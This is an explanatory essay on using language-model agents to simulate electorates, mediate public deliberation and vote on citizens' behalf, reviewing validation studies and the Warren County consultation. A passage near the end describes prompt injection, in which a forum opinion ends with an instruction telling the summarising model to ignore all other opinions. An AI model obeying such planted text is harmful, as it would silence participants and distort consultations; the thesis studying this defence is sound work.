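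Researchers can also simulate another country's electorate. In *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), agents play Americans who read the news from 2021 to 2025 and rate China from −10 to 10. The researchers work at a Chinese university and at People.cn, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. Their stated purpose is to assess geopolitical risk, and the article describes no attempt to influence anyone. They also checked their results against a Tsinghua University database of relations between China and other powers. The database isn't a survey of American opinion, so a good match wouldn't show that the agents respond to news as Americans do.

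Companies already sell simulated electorates. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) names Aaru's Dynamo, which builds synthetic American voters from census data, as an early commercial example. Whether a campaign tests an honest slogan or a lie on such voters, the results will mislead it if they don't react as real people would. Outsiders can audit a public chatbot, but when a campaign runs these tests on a private computer, they see only the message it finally chose.

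## How far can simulated citizens be trusted?

A simulated electorate can be right in four ways. Its totals can match the real ones, each agent can match the person it represents, the agents can change their minds as people do, and the results can hold up under small design changes that shouldn't matter. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Studies from 2026 find that simulations sometimes get totals right but are much worse at matching individuals and reproducing changes of opinion. Testing a slogan or a policy on simulated voters requires those changes of opinion to be accurate.

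### The right total from the wrong people

Suppose the town has 50 older and 50 younger residents, and a simulation gives each of them an agent.

| | Residents for closing the street | Agents for closing the street |
|---|---|---|
| 50 older | 20 | 40 |
| 50 younger | 40 | 20 |
| All 100 | 60 | 60 |

The total is exactly right, yet at least 40 agents hold the wrong opinion, because 20 errors in one direction cancel 20 in the other. The errors stop cancelling when the two groups vote at different rates. If 80% of older residents vote but only 40% of younger ones do, 32 of the 60 real voters (53%) choose to close the street, while the simulation predicts 40 of 60 (67%).

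*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers matched the population's averages but varied far too little. Nearly half of the estimated links between people's traits and their answers differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of those ran in the opposite direction. According to *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), another team's simulated voters exaggerated the differences between sexes, ethnic groups, ages and levels of education even as the overall election result became more accurate.

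Newer models haven't solved this. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put eight two-option policy questions to 640 Korean personas running on GPT-6-sol. The share choosing each option differed from national surveys by an average of 31 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where one demographic group in the surveys favoured an option more than another group did, the personas got the direction of the difference right in 49 and reversed it in 51. The average gap from the surveys was 41 points when the model was given no persona and 30 when it was given a sex, age, education and region. Adding a full life story didn't help. The personas were also too alike. On the original environmental questionnaire, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4 to 8% of the time, while two such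 personas did so 46 to 47% of the time.

A simulated population can match the real totals on every question and still contain unrealistic people, because totals don't show which answers go together in one person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) treats each respondent as a set of 100 answers and measures how far each real person is from the most similar generated one. It takes the distance within which 95% of real people have a match and divides it by the same distance measured between real people. A score of 1 means the generated group is as good as another sample of humans, and higher scores are worse. On two American surveys, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A program that drew each answer separately at random, in the right proportions, could give one person a devout churchgoer's view of abortion and an atheist's view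 of prayer. It still scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than any of the models on the same survey in the main tests.

The comparison slightly favors the random program, because the researchers had fitted it to the people it was tested against. When they corrected the language models' totals question by question, all six scored slightly better than the program. But a simple statistical model that also captured how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04 and 1.09, and no language model matched it in any setting.

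Some of the error in simulating citizens arises because people are hard to predict by any method. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave language models each Taiwanese respondent's answers to some questions from a 2024 election survey and had them predict the answers to others. The models predicted 52% of the answers correctly, within six points of a statistical model trained on the same population. Accuracy was 67% for attitudes to parties but 23% for sovereignty, a central issue in Taiwanese elections.

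Large simulations also look more precise than they are. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) treats GPT-3.5's simulated answers as if they came from a real survey and calculates margins of error in the usual way. The questions asked Americans in 2020 how warmly they felt towards various groups and politicians. The true average fell inside the margin of error for only 3% of the questions.

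A margin of error covers only random sampling error. It falls from about 3 points with 1,000 agents to 0.3 with 100,000, so a bigger simulation always looks more precise. But adding agents doesn't reduce a model's bias. The model that overstated Trump's lead in Georgia would have overstated it by about as much with a million agents.

### One person, one simulated double

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict changes in individual people's opinions. The researchers recruited 391 people in Britain and asked about three topics: universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Participants rated their opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from r/ChangeMyView, rated their opinion again, and ranked the comments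 by how convincing they were.

Six models then simulated each participant. Each model received the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first opinion, along with the same three comments, and had to predict the second opinion and the ranking. This gave 1,173 comparisons for each model.

| Model | Average difference, human minus model | Average size of the error |
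|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

In the middle column, errors in opposite directions cancel. Only Llama's errors leaned reliably to one side, so by this measure five of the six models did well. The last column ignores direction, and GPT-5 Mini ranks second to last in it despite having the best average in the middle column. Even the lowest error in the last column, 0.64, is not very impressive, because many people didn't change their opinion at all, and a program that repeated everyone's first answer would also have been close much of the time.

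The models also differed from people in consistent ways. They gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones, with small exceptions for two models. They changed their opinions more often than people did, but usually by only one step. People tended to keep their opinions or change them by more.

The agents were no better than chance at predicting which comments people would find convincing. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the opposite, agreement between each person and the matching agent averaged between −0.04 and 0.02. A campaign that used these models to pick the message voters would find most convincing would do about as well picking at random. People disagreed with one another about which comments were good, while each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever persona it was given.

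In all of these tests, the prompt included the person's real first opinion. When the researchers left it out and had the models supply it from the rest of the persona, all six produced an unrealistic spread of opinions, again with too few people at the extremes. All six then got the second opinions systematically wrong.

Adding more demographic details or personality scores to the personas probably wouldn't fix this, since removing either or both made no consistent difference in the three models tested. Hardly any of those traits predicted which real participants would change their minds, so they were of little use to a model. The model needed the person's actual view of the subject, but many simulations of online debate start from random opinions.

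Pohl and colleagues avoided topics closely tied to people's identity, and their participants read only three comments on each topic, so the results may not apply to a long argument about abortion. The comments were also public, so the models may have seen them in training, along with people's reactions. That would make the simulation look better than it is.

### How errors could grow over many rounds

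A typical simulation repeats this step many times, and each round after the first starts from the opinions the previous one produced. Pohl and colleagues warn that this can cause "simulation drift", because their models did tolerably well only when they started from real opinions.

Llama's average error, for example, was 0.12 points per update. If every error went the same way, they would add up to 1.2 points over ten rounds, more than the distance between "agree" and "neutral". The pull towards neutral answers could distort the results as much. If each round moved agents a tenth of the way to the middle, an agent who began at 2 would be at 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, after ten rounds. A town split into two angry camps would then seem to have become moderate through discussion. These calculations are illustrations, because the experiment had only one round and the errors might partly cancel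 in a longer run.

Conformity could build up in the same way. For *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (May 2026), Proma, Druckman and colleagues reran part of the 2024 experiment in which people rated political statements, saw other participants' responses and chose whom to follow. They had 12 models play 341 of the participants. For ten of the models, the spread of starting beliefs differed significantly from that of the real participants, and the highest correlation between any model's starting answers and the participants' was 0.31.

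The researchers also measured how closely participants' changes of belief tracked the gap between their own views and the views they saw. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, up to 0.55, though the agents chose whom to follow much as people had. These were open models, some very small, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest systems. But people in this experiment were fairly stubborn, and agents that give way a little too easily in every round will reach a consensus that real voters might never reach.

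Agents can also change their positions without seeing anyone else's arguments. Jang and colleagues had groups of six agents debate the Korean policy questions for three rounds, and between 35 and 50% of the agents changed sides. When each agent saw only its own earlier speeches, the groups ended up with almost the same split as in the debate in five of the six models, so the debate couldn't have caused most of the movement.

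The same researchers then tried to reproduce a real event. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among those who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at first, 59.3% after studying the arguments and 59.2% after a three-day session. Among agents built from 498 real survey records, initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89%, depending on the model. After the agents debated, support was between 31 and 49%, so the majority favoured stopping construction with all six models. All six gave the panel's real decision correctly when asked without a persona, so they did not lack information about the case.

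The simulated session lacked the real one's experts and moderators, and the panel's total may have stayed steady because opposing changes of opinion cancelled out. Even so, a government that had consulted these agents instead of the panel would have received the opposite recommendation.

Agents in this study were less likely to switch sides when an argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. This need not contradict the finding that agents conform too much, because that study measured movement towards the views on display, while this one measured whether it mattered who had expressed them. Agents may be easily swayed by the views they see without responding to other participants as people.

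Agents switched sides far less often when given a one-line reminder of their starting position. A designer could add or omit such a line without much thought, and that choice would determine how stubborn the simulated public is.

### When the layout decides the result

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, looked for choices of this kind in a standard game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 3 points. If only one does, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. If neither does, each gets 1.

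The persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise points. The researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, without changing its meaning, and ran each version 30 times. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted persona than with the paragraph. The largest gap between layouts was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who used only GPT-5.2 and the paragraph could have mistaken an effect of layout for a finding about human cooperation. Testing the layouts only on DeepSeek would have suggested that layout didn't matter.

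Other choices had little effect, though this was hard to predict in advance. Presenting the history of the game as a story instead of a table changed cooperation only slightly. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted on a social network, and neither the length of their memory nor how often they were active made a significant difference. Showing them ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 54% to 57%.

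A simulation's sensitivity to its setup can be informative if the detail that changes has a real counterpart. When the researchers started the network with slightly more links between like-minded agents, interactions within the same camp rose from 46 to 54% of the total. Real echo chambers presumably also depend on who knows whom, so this result shows which conditions a claim about them depends on. Sensitivity to whether a persona is written in bullet points is not informative in this way, because that formatting corresponds to nothing in society.

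The audit that Ye and colleagues propose begins before the results are in. Researchers state their claim, list the design choices that might affect it and say which of these correspond to real social conditions. They decide which alternatives to test, on which models, and what would count as the claim surviving. Afterwards they report every result and classify the claim as robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on the implementation, or inconclusive. The demands rise with the claim, as the street vote can illustrate:

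| Kind of claim | Example | What the audit must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Disabled drivers might become an issue | More than one prompt, random run and model |
| Mechanism | Residents soften because they hear from neighbours | Also personas, memory, rules of interaction, setting and measurement |
| Policy | The council should announce exemptions before the vote | The most demanding checks, because people may act on the result |

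Open-ended simulations and high stakes also call for more checking, which can be expensive. Testing every combination of three persona layouts, three descriptions of the game, four forms of memory and four models, with 30 runs each, takes 4,320 runs. Changing one thing at a time takes at most 1,200, but it misses effects that appear only when two choices are combined. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers focus on whatever is most likely to affect their claim and report what they did not check.

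An audit of this kind can't show that a simulation is accurate, because a result can be robust across models and still be wrong. The Korean personas were 23 to 31 points away from the real public in all six models.

### What most studies have checked

Long before language models, researchers simulated societies with agents that followed simple written rules, and critics complained that almost any such model could be tuned to fit almost any data. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language-model agents instead. In 14 of them, a main form of evidence was that the results resembled a well-known social pattern, such as herding. Twelve relied mainly on judges, who typically rated whether the agents were believable and might be the researchers themselves, paid online workers or another language model.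 Only 12 used comparison with data from people as a main test.

Believability is a poor test for a language model, because training rewards it for producing plausible text. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language-model agents may make simulations even harder to validate. Older simulations used rules that anyone could read, whereas nobody can trace why a language model gave a particular answer. The answer may come from stereotypes or from a memory of the event the researchers wanted to simulate. The journal version of their review is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

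*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a later and much larger audit, checks 576 simulations from 350 papers against six criteria, whose initials form the name. The percentages leave out studies that gave too little information to judge.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents with varied backgrounds | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents that react to one another, not to statistics in a prompt | 93% |
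| Memory | Agents that retain and update what they learn | 84% |
| Minimal control | Instructions that don't dictate the behaviour under study | 47% |
| Unawareness | A model that can't tell which experiment it is in | 38% |
| Realism | Comparison with data from people, not with a theory | 36% |

Only 14 studies met all six criteria. Six current models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment from its instructions 65% of the time, compared with 51% for older models in a smaller pilot. More capable models may therefore be less suitable as subjects, though recognising an experiment doesn't always change their behaviour. Jang and colleagues gave the nuclear plant in their study a fictional name but saw no real improvement.

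The auditors also repeated five published experiments with these faults removed. In one, about the spread of fake news, the original instructions had told agents to show confirmation bias, the habit of believing what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake story fell from 56% to 33%. In another, groups of three agents seemed to follow the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The study found that 61% of the groups were "balanced", meaning that two friends shared an enemy, all three were friends, or all three were enemies. When the agents had to work out from conversation who was friendly with whom, the figure fell to 34%. Even the original result was weak, because tossing a coin for each relationship would make 62.5% of groups balanced.

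The finding that 91% of studies break at least one rule is less serious than it sounds. Language models judged the studies' instructions and agreed only moderately with human reviewers, partly because the models counted ordinary personality traits as undue steering. A study can also break a rule and still reach the right conclusion. One of the five experiments, on how social networks grow, broke three of the rules, but its main pattern held after the corrections.

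### What defenders of the method propose

Many researchers who want to keep using simulations accept these findings and try to work around them. One approach is to calibrate the simulation on real data. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* compares simulated and real answers to 33 questions from 2016 and uses the gaps to correct the model's answers to later questions. This works only if the new question resembles the old ones. That assumption is reasonable for yearly ratings of the same politicians, but a town that has never voted on closing a street has no past gaps to learn from.

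Better personas might also help. Proma and colleagues report that Park and colleagues' interview-based agents reproduced their interviewees' answers almost as accurately as the interviewees themselves did two weeks later. This is the best evidence that a simulation can match individuals. But according to Kumagae and Kaneko, Park's team warned that such agents can predict answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across a population. Matching people's stable answers also doesn't show that the agents would react to a new argument as those people would. And a researcher who interviews 1,000 voters to build agents could instead ask them about the election directly.

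Formal tests of a simulation's adequacy could replace the judgement that it looks about right. In *Testing, not presuming, adequacy*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand luxury market, using a language model only once, to write profiles of buyers' tastes. They ran the simulator with thousands of settings to map the results it could produce, then checked whether the real market fell inside that range. It fell outside in all four parts of the market. The test also helped to locate the mismatch, which was mainly in how expensive the purchased brands were. A repair brought the simulator closer to the real market, but it still failed the test in all four parts. Election simulators could be tested the same way if their makers were willing to publish failures.

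The most modest defence of simulations is that they can screen explanations before anyone tests them on people, even if they don't forecast anything. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) use them this way in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. They add one sentence describing a behavioural rule to every agent's persona, compare the result with an otherwise identical run without it, and repeat this with different models and wordings. Of 23 rules, 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction. But different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality could push the outcome in opposite directions. In another simulation, agents' contributions changed before they had seen what anyone else did, so imitation couldn't have been the cause. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't replace evidence from people.

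Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments. The number of distinct reasons their agents gave nearly doubled over a discussion, and most agents gave reasons for both sides. A council might learn that it had forgotten about disabled drivers, whether or not the agents' votes reflected public opinion. The researchers had no record of the public's own arguments, so they couldn't check whether the agents missed important ones.

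### What to ask about a simulated election

Suppose a newspaper reports that 100,000 simulated residents gave the street closure 54% of the vote. These questions would help a reader decide how much to believe it:

- Did the researchers publish the forecast before the vote? If not, the model may have known the result, or the researchers may have kept adjusting the simulation until it fitted.
- How far off was the same simulator in earlier votes? If it typically misses by more than four points, 54% doesn't say who will win, and the number of agents is irrelevant.
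- Would a simple rule have done as well? ElectionSim barely beat a forecast that repeated the previous winner everywhere.
- Which models and wordings did the researchers try, and did they report them all? The choice of model alone changed the winner in FlockVote's simulation of Georgia.
- Does the simulation get groups right as well as the total? A forecast with the wrong age groups on each side will fail if turnout changes.
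- Where did the agents' first opinions come from? A recent survey of residents is a much better source than a model's guess from age and occupation.
- If the report says that a message or an event would change the result, has anyone tried it on real people? An experiment with actual residents can test that claim before a campaign or a council acts on it.

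## Can AI help people deliberate with one another?

If a council asks real residents for their views instead of relying on simulated ones, someone has to turn hundreds of answers into something people can discuss or agree on. AI mediators are meant to do this. In experiments, people have preferred an AI mediator's drafts to those of amateur human mediators, and have ended up slightly less divided. Outside the laboratory, a Kentucky county used AI to sort thousands of residents' ideas for a 25-year plan, though it is hard to say how much the ideas changed the plan.

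### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind named their mediator after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. The members of a group never talk to one another. If five residents used it to discuss closing the high street, the process would go like this:

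1. Each resident privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group, based on the five paragraphs.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each resident would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners. The residents rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
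6. Each resident privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The software drafts new statements that take the critiques into account. The residents rank them, then choose between the best new statement and the earlier one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes. The voting rule, the Schulze method, prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all of them. The predicted election only produces a shortlist, which the residents then vote on.

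### What the experiments found

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and nobody revised a statement after hearing critiques, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than an experienced mediator who can go back to the group.

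The machine's statements were also about 20% longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers corrected for length. Outside judges found the statements clearer and more informative, but not fairer as summaries or better at including the minority's view.

People's own opinions converged a little. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, grew by about eight points on average. When one member of a group of five switches to the majority side, the gap grows by 40 points, so the average effect amounts to about one such switch in every five discussions. Agreement didn't change in other groups, where people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. But opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

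The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, they discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that real assemblies hear. On five of the nine, opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, for example, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't move. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side were not significantly more likely to move to that side, which is some evidence against the machine having nudged everyone the same way. Every group used the machine, so the assembly can't show whether ordinary discussion would have had the same effect.

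In later work from the same circle of researchers, people used AI before the discussion instead of during it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were only assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than the video groups' discussions, which means the average chatbot group scored higher than about 62% of the video groups. The gain came from groups with real disagreement.

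The same language model ran the chatbot and did the scoring, so it may have given higher scores to people who picked up its way of arguing. The researchers found its scores consistent with another model's and with human judgements of 108 messages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### Maps and sets of statements

The Habermas Machine is designed to find one statement that a whole group can accept, whereas Polis, an older open-source platform, shows where people agree and disagree. Participants post short ideas and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights the ideas that unite or divide the groups. In a debate about the high street, it might identify one group that opposes every restriction on cars, another that wants them all, and a proposal for more benches that both groups support. Polis can include far more people than a meeting could,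 but it makes little use of the reasons behind their votes.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose a short set of statements that represents a population's views proportionally. They match each statement to an equal share of the participants and guarantee some representation to any group that has a common view and is at least as large as one share. If everyone in such a group would give some possible statement at least a certain rating, at least one member is matched to a statement that he or she rates that highly.

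If five statements represent ten residents, each statement stands for two people. Suppose two residents with disabled relatives would both give 4 out of 5 to "close the street, but let disabled drivers in". A set that assigns both of them statements they rate at 2 breaks the guarantee, because at least one of them must get a statement they rate at 4 or higher. If four residents shared this view, at least three would have to get such a statement, since leaving out any two would break the guarantee. The guarantee does not cover a resident who is alone in wanting a tram.

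The method builds the set one statement at a time. At each step, it finds the statement that some pair of the remaining residents would rate highest, matches the pair to it and sets them aside. This ensures the guarantee because, when the method matches the first of our two carers, both are still available, so it could have chosen the statement they rate at 4. Both people it matches, including that carer, must therefore rate the chosen statement at least 4.

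The proof assumes a model that always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly. No real model does, so Fish and colleagues also tried the method on people. They drew five statements about abortion policy from the written opinions of 100 Americans, then matched the statements to 100 others. In this second group, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

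### A county asks its residents

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, expects to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, it invited anyone who lived, worked or spent time there to say what they wanted to see over the next 25 years. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas*, nearly 8,000 people posted 3,940 ideas on Polis and cast more than a million votes. Sensemaker, a Gemini-based tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, then sorted the ideas into topics and wrote a report.

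This is a very large turnout for local politics. The county's elected head, Doug Gorman, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. But participants were self-selected and made up only about one in twenty of the county's residents. The average idea received roughly 250 votes, so most participants didn't vote on a typical idea.

More than half of the ideas won agreement from at least 80% of those who voted on them. That is less impressive than it sounds, because people could support more parks without giving up anything else. A budget would have forced them to choose between the parks and a new school, and probably revealed more conflict.

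Some action followed the consultation. Redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% positive feedback, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, and Gorman said that the county approached the federal government for funding on that basis. Volunteer groups of local leaders worked through the results, and their recommendations went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026 as the BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which has nine priorities and includes the riverfront. The groups combined the public's ideas with their own, so nobody can say how the plan would have differed without the consultation. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project* reports that Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute have since started a national project on the same model, called "We the People".

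### The case against AI mediation

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, accept that good summaries could make public consultations more useful, but object to replacing democratic procedures with a model's drafts and predictions. People in a democracy have conflicting interests, so every decision disappoints someone, and the procedure has to be acceptable to the losers too. The losers have a reason to accept a majority vote because they took part as equals and anyone can check the count. If a model produces the outcome by predicting what everyone would think, the losers can't check how it got there and may suspect bias or tampering.

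Predicting people's views also skips the discussion in which they meet their opponents and sometimes change their minds. Lazar and Manuali value this discussion for its own sake, not only because it leads to better decisions. They also doubt that we can learn much about real politics from the experiments. Paid volunteers with little at stake are unusually willing to compromise, and they may approve a statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related objection by the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself never said deliberation should aim at consensus.

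The system's designers answer some of this in a follow-up, Tessler, Evans and colleagues' *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They say the machine's statements were meant as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject, not as binding policy. Common ground can also take the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y", which gives a later vote or negotiation a clearer starting point. To make the model's predictions more transparent, they suggest showing participants their predicted votes and letting them correct them. They concede that they don't know whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real, or whether some would misstate their views to influence the result.

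In a group of five, this is a fairly good reply, because everyone can read the statement, vote on it and see whether it includes their point. Lazar and Manuali also overstate one piece of evidence. They write that 16% of the people in the abortion study saw a significant divergence from their views, but all except one of those 16 people felt at least "well" represented. The reply is weaker for large groups, where nobody can compare a statement with a thousand opinions.

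### Do minority views survive the drafting?

In the small groups, the statements mostly gave weight to minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. These figures come from software that places each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree", so they measure which way a statement leans, but not whether it includes the minority's reasons.

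Models do worse when they summarise many opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one of them about tariffs. Every model was worse at representing opinions whose writers had said they held a minority view. Summaries can also change with the order in which the model receives the opinions, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026).

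The designers of the Habermas Machine propose handling large groups in layers. A thousand residents would split into 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. People could inspect the statements at every level. But if 100 of the residents share an unusual view and sit one to a table, each is outnumbered nine to one, and the view could disappear in the first round. If the thousand residents were instead represented by ten statements under Fish and colleagues' guarantee, those 100 people would be just enough to claim one.

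Organisers can test for this easily. They can shuffle the opinions to see whether the summary changes, or add a known minority view to see whether it appears in the summary. They can also ask people who hold that view to rate the summary. The Habermas Machine collects both predicted and actual rankings, so its operators could check whether the predictions are less accurate for some groups, such as people who don't write standard English.

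### Who controls the mediator?

Whoever runs an AI mediator decides which question people answer, which model drafts the statements and how the software picks the winning statement. This last decision is political, though it may sound technical. Suppose five residents rate one statement 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The first wins by 21 to 19 if the ratings are added up, but the second wins if the rule favors the least satisfied person. Experiments with an early version of the Habermas Machine included both kinds of rule.

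Google plays a large role in this field. Its researchers built the Habermas Machine, and its incubator helped launch the Kentucky consultation and supplied the tool that summarised it. Nothing suggests that the company slanted either, but residents shouldn't have to take that on trust. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a "democratic system card", a public document that describes how such a system works and what it leaves out. According to the paper's sample card for the Habermas Machine, the system doesn't inform participants about the issue.

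Publishing the data allows a stronger check, because outsiders can then run the same opinions through another company's model or count the same votes under another rule. The DeepMind team has published its data. A web page called *Improving Bowling Green / Warren County* lets readers see which comments from a Polis poll about the area are chosen as representative under different rules, some based on popularity and others on proportional representation. If the choice of rule changes what the public appears to want, officials should know that before they act.

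Open participation is also a weakness. Someone could use fake accounts to add 125 votes in favour of an idea that has 250 votes, raising its support from 70% to 80%, unless the platform detected the accounts. Organisers who recruit people by lot and check who they are, as citizens' assemblies do, are much harder to fool this way but hear from far fewer people.

It may also be hard to get people to take part. Lazar and Manuali think that deliberation suffers more from citizens' reluctance to spend time on it than from a shortage of mediators. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator saves the organisers work, but participants still have to read, write and come back, so some researchers would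 rather send an agent in the citizen's place.

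## Could AI agents deliberate and vote for us?

The idea of having an agent act in a citizen's place is older than the models that might make it work. In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed digital twins, which his website, *Augmented Democracy*, presents as a way for people to have a direct say in far more decisions than they can now. CCCB Lab's *Augmented Democracy* describes a related hope that the public could vote on every law before parliament, which would show how closely representatives follow their voters.

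Models can predict many of a person's policy choices, but they make more mistakes about some groups than others. Agents built on similar models may also all make the same mistakes. In the largest trial with people, participants preferred having an AI representative to giving their views to a single AI system, but most would still rather have spoken for themselves.

### Predicting a citizen's choices

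*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. A volunteer might choose, for example, between curbing tax evasion and privatising state companies. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

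The best model got 77% of the choices right, and three others got about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models beat a rule of always picking the policies of the candidate on the voter's side in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also got 65 to 77% right when both policies came from the same candidate, where that rule doesn't apply. Some of that success may come from learning which policies nearly everyone likes, which requires no knowledge of the individual.

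The agents predicted each volunteer's vote from a description, without seeing the volunteer's earlier choices, so two volunteers with the same description would have had the same agent. A real service could learn from a citizen's past choices, which should make it more accurate.

All six models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education. The researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing them, so the volunteers' leaning to the left can't explain the gap. The cause may be the text the companies first trained the models on, or these groups' choices may be harder to guess from a short description. In either case, an election that used such agents would miscount some groups' wishes more often than others'.

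Group totals were easier to estimate than individual choices. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity among all 267. When a model trained on those 13 also predicted the choices of about 50 others, the figure rose to about 75%. Such predictions are useful to a pollster with a tiny sample, but they don't help a citizen whose agent votes wrongly.

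In a 2026 thesis, Gudiño-Rosero extends this work from citizens to parties. He builds an agent for each Swiss lawmaker from parliamentary records and has agents from the same party draft statements together. He then tests whether these statements cover more of the party's internal disagreements than its official communications do. A simulated party is harder to check than a simulated citizen, because no single person can say whether it got the party's view right.

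The thesis also covers prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to a model inside ordinary text. On the town forum, a resident could end an opinion about the high street with an instruction to ignore all other opinions. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on opinions from a British deliberation and found that reasoning makes a model harder to manipulate.

### When agents fill in the ballot

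*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared the votes of 180 students in Zurich with 180 ballots each from GPT-4 and Llama 2. The students had voted on how to spend an imaginary 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 city projects. When voters could approve any number of projects, the students approved between 2 and 24, with a median of 10. The median was 5 for GPT-4 and 7 for Llama 2, and the models' ballots varied much less.

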